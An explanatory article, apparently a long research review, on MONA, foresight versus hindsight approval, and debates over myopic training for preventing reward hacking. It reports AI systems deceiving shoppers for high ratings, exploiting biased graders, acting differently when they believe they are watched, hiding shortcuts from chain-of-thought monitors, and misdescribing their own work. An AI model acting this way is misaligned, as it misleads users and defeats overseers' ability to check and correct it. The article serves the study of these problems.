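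The approval in the camera experiment came from a computed policy, which was more exact than anything a real overseer would have. Heath therefore replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

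In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hack back. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, but it does show that MONA's near-perfect result in this task depended on a very good source of approval.

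Heath also reran the version of the grid world that uses exact planning instead of a neural network. The 91.5% and 0.0% figures come from the original data, not a new training run. Heath did not repeat the coding or loan experiments.

### How large a step, and how many

MONA prevents only hacks that take more than one step, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. If the robot wrote its list and did the week's work as a single step, the owner would rate both together, and the robot would again do better by writing an easy list.

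Most tasks have a natural step, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. This may allow long steps for a weak agent, but an agent far more capable than people may need very short ones, and nobody knows how short.

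A designer can also let the agent optimize over several steps. With a horizon of M steps, its objective becomes

E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_M] + the overseer's approval at the end

When M is 1, this is MONA, and when M covers the whole task, it is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a low discount factor, a fixed cutoff gives no weight to rewards beyond it. A five-step cutoff excludes a reward 20 steps away, but with a γ of 0.9 that reward still counts for 12% of its value, so a large enough one could motivate a long plan.

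When M is greater than 1, distant rewards can still influence the agent indirectly. Its current choice takes its next choice into account, and that next choice will depend on rewards one step beyond its current horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than optimizing for those rewards directly, but say its effects are hard to predict.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunity for hacking, but not always. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that looks better after two steps turns out badly later.

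The safe horizon also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version of the grid world with four translucent boxes, the researchers varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could look without learning it. But a designer who wants to prevent unforeseen hacks doesn't know how many steps they take, so she has to guess conservatively.

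### The case for judging after the fact

MONA relies on foresight approval, in which the overseer judges an action by the consequences she expects. In hindsight approval, she judges it after seeing its actual or simulated consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that foresight is the weaker basis for approval because an AI system can influence what a person expects.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and an assistant falsely says that two of the models in the shop have it. The shopper is pleased and gives the assistant a high rating, but later finds out that she bought the wrong television. Training on her immediate rating therefore teaches the assistant to raise her expectations instead of helping her.

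Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages. Let U be how well things turn out for the person, by her own preferences:

foresight value = E[U], using the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], using a simulator's beliefs about the world

The assistant can raise the foresight value by using the conversation to mislead the person. If the designer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's information about the world, the assistant can't distort that information. The simulator may still be inaccurate, but the assistant can't gain by making it less accurate.

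In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the item meets the customer's requirement, and the customer sees this outcome before giving feedback. The researchers compared this with feedback given straight after the conversation.

They used a score called true utility to measure how well customers actually did. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy an item that doesn't meet their requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,600 when a suitable item costs $1,000 scores 0.625. The table gives the results for the language model Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

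| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Assistants trained on immediate feedback made customers very happy but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight feedback left customers better off than buying nothing would have, even when the simulator was the much smaller model that the assistant was based on. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

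The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two finished assistants, both built on a different model, Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and the participants rated the assistant again.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
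| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against relying on foresight. People rated the two assistants almost equally at the time, although one left them much worse off. When a user can't check the facts, her immediate approval may contain almost no information about whether the advice was honest.

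The experiment's support for hindsight has limits. People tested the finished assistants, but language models provided all the training feedback. The researchers also designed the task so that the assistant knew facts the customer didn't.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the feedback gets closer to the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. If she sees N steps of the outcome, ignoring the later steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With a γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only the effect of stopping early, not errors in the simulator.

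### What each kind of approval protects against

Farquhar and colleagues reply that telling people what they want to hear is a single-step hack, which they don't claim MONA prevents. They focus on the multi-step hacks that hindsight can encourage, and cite the loan agent that learned to exploit a frozen decision-maker. They think it will be safer, for future systems more capable than people, to use foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers better tools for checking an agent's work.

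In the television example, such help could be as simple as the shop's product list, which would let an overseer spot the false claim without waiting for the purchase. A shopper without the list would approve of the lie, and MONA would then reinforce it. Hindsight protects against this kind of error because the outcome reveals what the overseer couldn't check.

The loan experiment shows the opposite case. The summary looked acceptable, and its consequences scored well only because the score was biased. An evaluator who judged the summary by that score would have rewarded the hack. Foresight approval protected against this because the overseer judged the summary without knowing how the resulting decision would score.

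In both setups, an AI system writes something, someone else makes a decision based on it, and the system earns approval according to the result. In the shop, the result is whether the television meets the shopper's requirement, which is what she cares about, so an assistant that steers her towards a better result is doing its job. In the loan task, however, the labels reward something the designers want to prevent. Hindsight is therefore the better choice when people can trust the measure of the outcome more than their first impressions, while foresight is better when a capable agent could make the outcome look better than it is.

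Forecasting is a favorable case for rewarding a model in hindsight. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to predict real events and rewards them according to what happened. It argues that the outcome adds new evidence, whereas a language model acting as judge only reevaluates the information the predictor already had and may pass on its own biases. Unlike an agent that acts in the world, the model can't improve its score by influencing the events, because they have already taken place by the time training starts.

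*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that feedback based only on outcomes, even when they are recorded honestly, doesn't separate what happened from whether the agent could have anticipated it, so a reckless crossing of Christiano's bridge earns full credit if the bridge holds. The paper proposes adding the gap between the agent's prediction and the result as a training signal.

Recent methods for training agents on long tasks often pass information from outcomes back to earlier actions, which MONA forbids. For example, *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight to estimate how much each action contributed to the result. Better credit assignment should help an agent learn good plans, but if the final reward is flawed, it should also help the agent learn which early steps made a hack possible.

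Researchers know less about such hacks than about single shortcuts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by agents. It also describes agents that call a search tool to satisfy a requirement and then guess the answer anyway. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves hacking over several turns to future work and suggests it may become more pronounced as tasks get longer.

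## What short-sighted training costs and does not guarantee

Others had considered training an agent only on immediate approval before Farquhar and colleagues, who cite an early critic of the idea, Richard Ngo. In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, Ngo argued that such training makes the overseer's job much harder without making the agent clearly safer. A long exchange followed in the comments, mainly with Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper.

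Ngo objects that short-sighted training makes the overseer's job harder. If an agent sends an email, for example, the overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, she can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then. The algorithm passes some of the credit back to the email, so she only has to recognize a good result. Ngo accepts that this advantage disappears for plans that take years or decades, since nobody can wait that long to give feedback.

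### Turning approval into reward

His central argument is that a designer can rewrite any approval function as a reward function that makes a far-sighted agent act the same way. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. The converted reward is

r(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and it counts as 0 if the task has ended. For a far-sighted agent, the optimal action values satisfy

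Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)

averaged over the possible next states if chance plays a part. If we try M as the solution, the right-hand side becomes

M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′) + γ max M(s′, a′) = M(s, a)

so M satisfies the equation. When γ is below 1 and approval stays within fixed limits, the equation has only one solution, so Q\* and M are the same function. The far-sighted agent takes the action with the highest Q\*, which is the action the overseer approves of most.

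We can check this with the two garden tiles. When the dog added up its owner's praise with a γ of 0.95, it walked back and forth between A and B forever. The table converts the same praise.

| Step | Owner's approval | Best approval at the next step | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B into the house | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From B back to A | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.725 |
| From A to B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45 |

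Walking from A to B and then into the house now returns −0.45 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the owner's approval for the step from A to B. Stepping back from B to A, walking back to B and then going in returns −0.725 − 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.9025 × 1 = −0.25, which equals her approval for stepping back. Going straight in from B returns 1, so the far-sighted dog goes in.

The subtraction removes the double counting in the honey example, where praise for each step already included the value of what came later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which is that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. The owner cares about tile B only as a way into the house, but a dog that adds up her praise treats reaching the tile as an end in itself.

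Ngo concedes that the conversion can be difficult, because the designer needs to know the highest approval available in the next state. That takes four judgments when an agent can walk in four directions, but nobody could judge every option when the action is writing a paragraph.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The argument compares two ideal agents that receive different signals. It doesn't show that a short-sighted and a far-sighted learner will behave alike when they receive the same signal, and the example of the dog on the two tiles shows they may not. Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of learner the same signal in their language-model experiments, so their results don't conflict with Ngo's argument.

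Shah accepted the mathematics but asked why a designer who already had the approvals would convert them. The overseer has already worked out which actions lead to good results (credit assignment), so a learner can be trained to predict her approvals as fixed targets. After the conversion, a far-sighted learner has to repeat that work, and its targets change as its own estimates change. Ngo agreed that the conversion on its own makes learning harder. He saw a benefit only if the overseer could also use later rewards to correct her earlier misjudgments.

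Shah's main argument for approval was that small errors in it are less dangerous than small errors in a reward function. A small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan score highest, because a far-sighted agent can pursue almost any goal more effectively with more resources and less interference. A small error in approval is unlikely to do this unless the overseer approves of the steps towards disaster. His example was a boat in a racing game that went round in circles because this earned more points than racing. He argued that a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

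He admitted that a person giving rewards live might also have stopped the boat. In that case, he claimed that people judge actions better than they design rewards. The experiments with virtual dogs support this for simple tasks where the teacher knows the right route.

Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of actions to the extent that she expects them to lead to more berries, she will also approve of gaining power and resources when they help. Shah answered that she would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo said that an equally attentive person could penalize this through the reward.

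Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks people usually judge actions this way. Most people reject killing one person to give his organs to five others, and Shah doubts that they reach this view by predicting outcomes. Ngo was thinking of agents that discover strategies nobody has tried, where habits and rules of thumb offer little guidance. Shah expected the overseer, with help from other AI systems, to be more capable than the agent, so she could recognize a good strategy even if she hadn't thought of it herself.

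Alex Turner, another participant, pointed out that every policy is optimal for some reward function, even that of an agent that picks its actions at random, and nobody would conclude that such an agent seeks power. The equivalence alone therefore doesn't show whether approval is dangerous. To find that out, one has to look at how the overseer decides what to approve.

Abram Demski proposed that training should count as short-sighted, for safety purposes, only if small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause large errors in the outcome. Independent mistakes about separate questions would meet this criterion, but a wrong belief about human values that affected thousands of judgments in the same direction would not, even if the algorithm used a γ of 0. Demski didn't know how to turn the criterion into a definition, but it explains why the random noise that Farquhar and colleagues added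 to their overseer's approval was a fairly gentle test.

### When looking ahead exposes the overseer

Short-sighted training reinforces a series of steps only if the overseer approves of each one when the agent takes it. Ngo doubted that this would protect the overseer from manipulation, because she has to imagine what comes next.

He considered an agent that writes novels one paragraph at a time. It plans a book that will sell well but also contains propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book in detail. In doing so she reads the propaganda, which influences her to rate the opening slightly higher. Training then reinforces the plan to manipulate her, even though γ is 0.

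If the overseer predicts the book only roughly, she might avoid the propaganda, but Ngo argued that she then can't reward any plan that depends on details. For example, an overseer who wants a rocket can't approve of making its nuts and bolts unless she knows, months in advance, which ones it will need. He thought it unlikely that her predictions could be precise enough for engineering but too vague to reproduce effective persuasion.

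This dilemma is less severe if the overseer can rely on general knowledge. She may approve of making a bolt because the design calls for it, without picturing the launch. Ngo's point still holds for plans whose merit lies in details she can't foresee, and the agent will not learn those plans.

The overseer could also watch the whole attempt before giving approval, with each action still trained separately. Ngo called this form of hindsight approval "semi-myopia". It makes the overseer's job easier but leaves her more open to manipulation, as with the loan agent that learned to exploit a frozen decision-maker.

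Ngo was also unconvinced by arguments about tampering. He granted that if an agent can raise its later feedback, far-sighted training will reinforce that behavior much more strongly than short-sighted training will. But he thought even basic precautions would prevent an agent from stumbling on a way to alter its training code. He argued that an agent that managed it would already have intended to tamper, and that designers should ask where that intention came from. He described this part of his argument as very speculative. Uesato and colleagues deliberately put the feedback within the agent's reach, so their experiments can't show how often tampering would happen in a well-protected system.

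### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Training with a γ of 0 is short-sighted, but the agent it produces may still think about the long term in every decision, because γ describes how the algorithm adjusts the agent, not how the agent chooses. Suppose an overseer's approval happens to equal Q\* for some goal. An agent trained on that approval gets good ratings if it picks the actions with the highest Q\*, and one way to find them is to plan many steps ahead.

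Two agents could therefore earn identical ratings for different reasons. One might choose each action by predicting what the overseer would want at that step. The other might pursue its estimate of her goal, and choose the same actions as long as that estimate is accurate. The ratings would not favor the first agent over the second, and the two could behave very differently once the overseer stopped watching.

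Shah agreed with Ngo and did not consider short-sighted thinking a major benefit of short-sighted training. Evan Hubinger, who also took part in the discussion, cared more about the thinking than the training. He hoped that an agent would have no reason to deceive anyone for later advantage if its only goal at each moment was to give the answer its overseer would give. He thought imitating an overseer might produce such an agent. Ngo and Shah asked what in the training would select for it.

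Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step reward hacking, but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do it. They note that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained only to predict the next word. They also warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", that character may lead it to pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

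### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner (2022) makes a related argument that also applies to far-sighted training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that an agent trained with reward need not want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He did not expect most trained agents to become reward optimizers.

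Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network so that whatever led to the action becomes more likely in similar situations. The network was probably processing the trash and the bin at the time, so the press strengthens the tendency to recognize trash and put it away. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no motive to press it, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and a robot that cares about tidiness would stop tidying.

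One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If the robot always earned its reward in a room with blue walls, the same argument would imply that it wants blue walls. Another objection is that some algorithms are proven to reach the policy with the highest return. Those proofs generally assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A real-world agent that did this would soon destroy itself, so Turner doesn't think the proofs apply.

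The original argument covers policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. In these methods, as in COACH, the feedback is a number that multiplies an adjustment to the policy. VI-TAMER, by contrast, is designed to maximize human feedback. It predicts the feedback and searches for the route with the largest total. The post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

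By Turner's argument, the choice between reward and verdict has different effects on different kinds of agent. It determines what a planner such as VI-TAMER pursues, but for a neural network trained by policy gradients, it determines which actions each signal reinforces. In the example of the roses, it determines whether Friday's rating also reinforces Monday's easy list, even if the robot never thinks about ratings. Neither choice determines what the robot will come to want.

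Turner has since revised part of his case. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would form its goals before it had any concept of reward. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen such thoughts from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though researchers had gradually led it towards doing so. He thinks most of what people call reward hacking is finding an unintended way to score well on a task, which his argument never ruled out.

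Tests of current models show that such hacking is more than a habit and can depend on what the model believes about its situation. *Why do models task game* found that beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and points for partial success affected whether the model DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

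These models take account of who is watching, but that doesn't show whether they are pursuing reward, a finished task or something else. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who had studied the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 rejected the view that it was simply seeking reward and concluded that nobody could tell what it was seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

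### Judging the reasoning as well as the result

If reward strengthens whatever led up to an action, a developer might want to judge the model's reasoning directly. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *CoT Monitoring* describes a training run in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model and was very effective at catching reward hacking. A developer could then penalize any reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

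Google estimated what training on a model's reasoning can do by analyzing an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

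If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning was responsible.

In that run, the model was judged on its reasoning as well as its result, and it adapted by changing what it wrote. Something similar happened with the monitor in the loan experiment. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal to rate each step of an agent's thinking, because raters can only judge the thoughts that the agent reveals. Google's run doesn't test MONA, however, because a model's reasoning and answer would usually count as one step under MONA, which makes a shortcut within them a single-step hack.

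A developer can also unintentionally put pressure on a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the reward function during training. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed.

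A model can also learn unwanted behavior when nobody penalizes its reasoning and every rewarded answer is correct. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports a model that hacked more after such training. In 32% of the reasoning traces that the researchers analyzed, the model stated an intention to pass the tests. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens the reasoning behind an answer along with the answer.

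### The same reward with permission

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it earns reward by cheating. They first taught a model certain ways to cheat on programming tasks, using documents that resembled its ordinary training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's production training. They chose environments that already allowed those tricks, and problems that were hard to solve honestly.

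The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When the training instructions permitted cheating in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

The environments gave the same reward for the same trick in both cases, but what the model learned depended on whether the trick was a violation or permitted. A learner that only added up reward would have no use for the permission, since it changed neither the available actions nor their rewards. Similarly, in the findings on punishment, people drew different lessons from the same penalty depending on what they already believed about the act and the authority. The result doesn't show that the model understood the reward as a message from its trainers, because the instructions may have just changed which of its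 existing tendencies the reward strengthened.

It is still unclear how general the effect is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments with openly available models and software. The models consistently learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior appeared in only some tests. When training penalized them for drifting from the starting model, they hacked while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. So a model can learn to hide a shortcut even when no penalty targets its reasoning.

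*Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) reports that common interventions can hide this sort of misbehavior behind triggers in the context. A model that behaves well in the usual tests may still misbehave when something in the context resembles its training.

### Good plans that nobody can follow

The clearest drawback of short-sighted training is that it can miss good plans when the overseer can't see why they are good. For example, top players first took move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol for a blunder. AlphaGo learned from a simple reward for winning. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to obtain with MONA, because an overseer would not have approved of it. Ngo argued more broadly that if AlphaGo's designers had needed to understand the merits of each move before they could train the program, they might have taken years or decades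 longer.

A MONA agent can still outperform people, but it gives up every plan that its overseer can't endorse in advance, whether the plan is brilliant or harmful.

The price depends on how many of those plans are harmful and how much harm they do. Suppose an unexplained plan that scores well is worth 10 more than the best plan the overseer understands if it is genuine, and costs 200 if it is a hack. If p is the share of such plans that are hacks, giving all of them up is worthwhile when

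200p > 10(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 5%. If a hack costs only 10, because someone will notice it and undo the damage, p has to be above 50%. In Go, p is 0, since the rules define winning exactly, and a short-sighted agent would lose good moves and gain nothing.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments don't measure this drawback, because none of them included a task whose best strategy was honest but beyond the overseer's understanding.

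Short-sighted training also takes more of the overseer's time, because she has to evaluate steps as well as results. Ngo said he would think better of it if working out which early actions deserve credit for a late result turned out to be a major bottleneck for ordinary reinforcement learning. In that case, an overseer who identified those actions would save the learner a great deal of work.

### Scoring steps and scoring results

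Training isn't short-sighted just because it scores the steps (process supervision) rather than the final result (outcome supervision), which is how developers often describe the choice. It also matters what the scores are based on and whether the algorithm lets later scores reinforce earlier steps.

| Training method | What gets a score | Basis of the score | Later scores reinforce earlier steps |
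|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | The final result | What happened | Yes |
| Ordinary training with step scores | Each step | A judgment of the step | Yes |
| Step scores calculated from outcomes | Each step | How attempts that included the step turned out | Often, and the scores already contain the outcome |
| MONA | Each step | How useful the overseer expects the step to be | No |

The ordinary agents in Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments belong in the second row. They still learned to hack over two steps because the algorithm added the scores together.

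The approach in the third row is attractive because it needs no human judges. A program can complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this approach for MONA because it gives the agent a reason to set up whatever leads to a high final score.

Training in 2025 and 2026 used all these kinds of information but relied heavily on results. The programming environments at Anthropic rewarded results that a model could fake. *OffSeeker* compared whole research attempts, and Jiang and colleagues used hindsight to divide credit for a result among the actions that led to it. *Agentic-DPO* came closer to judging each step individually, by comparing single actions with an expert's. Scoring the outcome has an advantage when a program can check the result exactly, as with a proof, because the model can find solutions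 that no judge would have expected. The case for judging steps is stronger when the check is imperfect and the agent can influence it.

### Advice for early 2025 and what has changed

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They considered those systems too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify the loss in performance. Developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious damage, so Farquhar and colleagues advised them to improve their monitoring first. They presented MONA as preparation for agents far more capable than people.

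They make an exception when a developer cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. They also advise against combining a monitor's penalty with full-length reinforcement learning unless the developer will accept hidden reasoning.

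Farquhar and colleagues do not appear to have revised this advice, but the conditions it relied on have weakened. Agents now do longer and more consequential work, and their shortcuts can be harder to spot. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on tasks where cheating was tempting, the model seemed to cheat on almost none, and the few cases the grader flagged looked like grading errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. This result and Google's unmentioned shortcuts make it less safe to assume that developers will notice reward hacking in time.

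These shortcuts don't show that developers should now adopt MONA. Most of them took place within a single task and a single evaluation, where an overseer who believed the model's description would have approved the work, so MONA would have reinforced the false description. Evidence that agents were acting over several steps to influence their own later evaluations, in ways that monitoring missed, would be a much stronger reason to adopt MONA despite its drawbacks.
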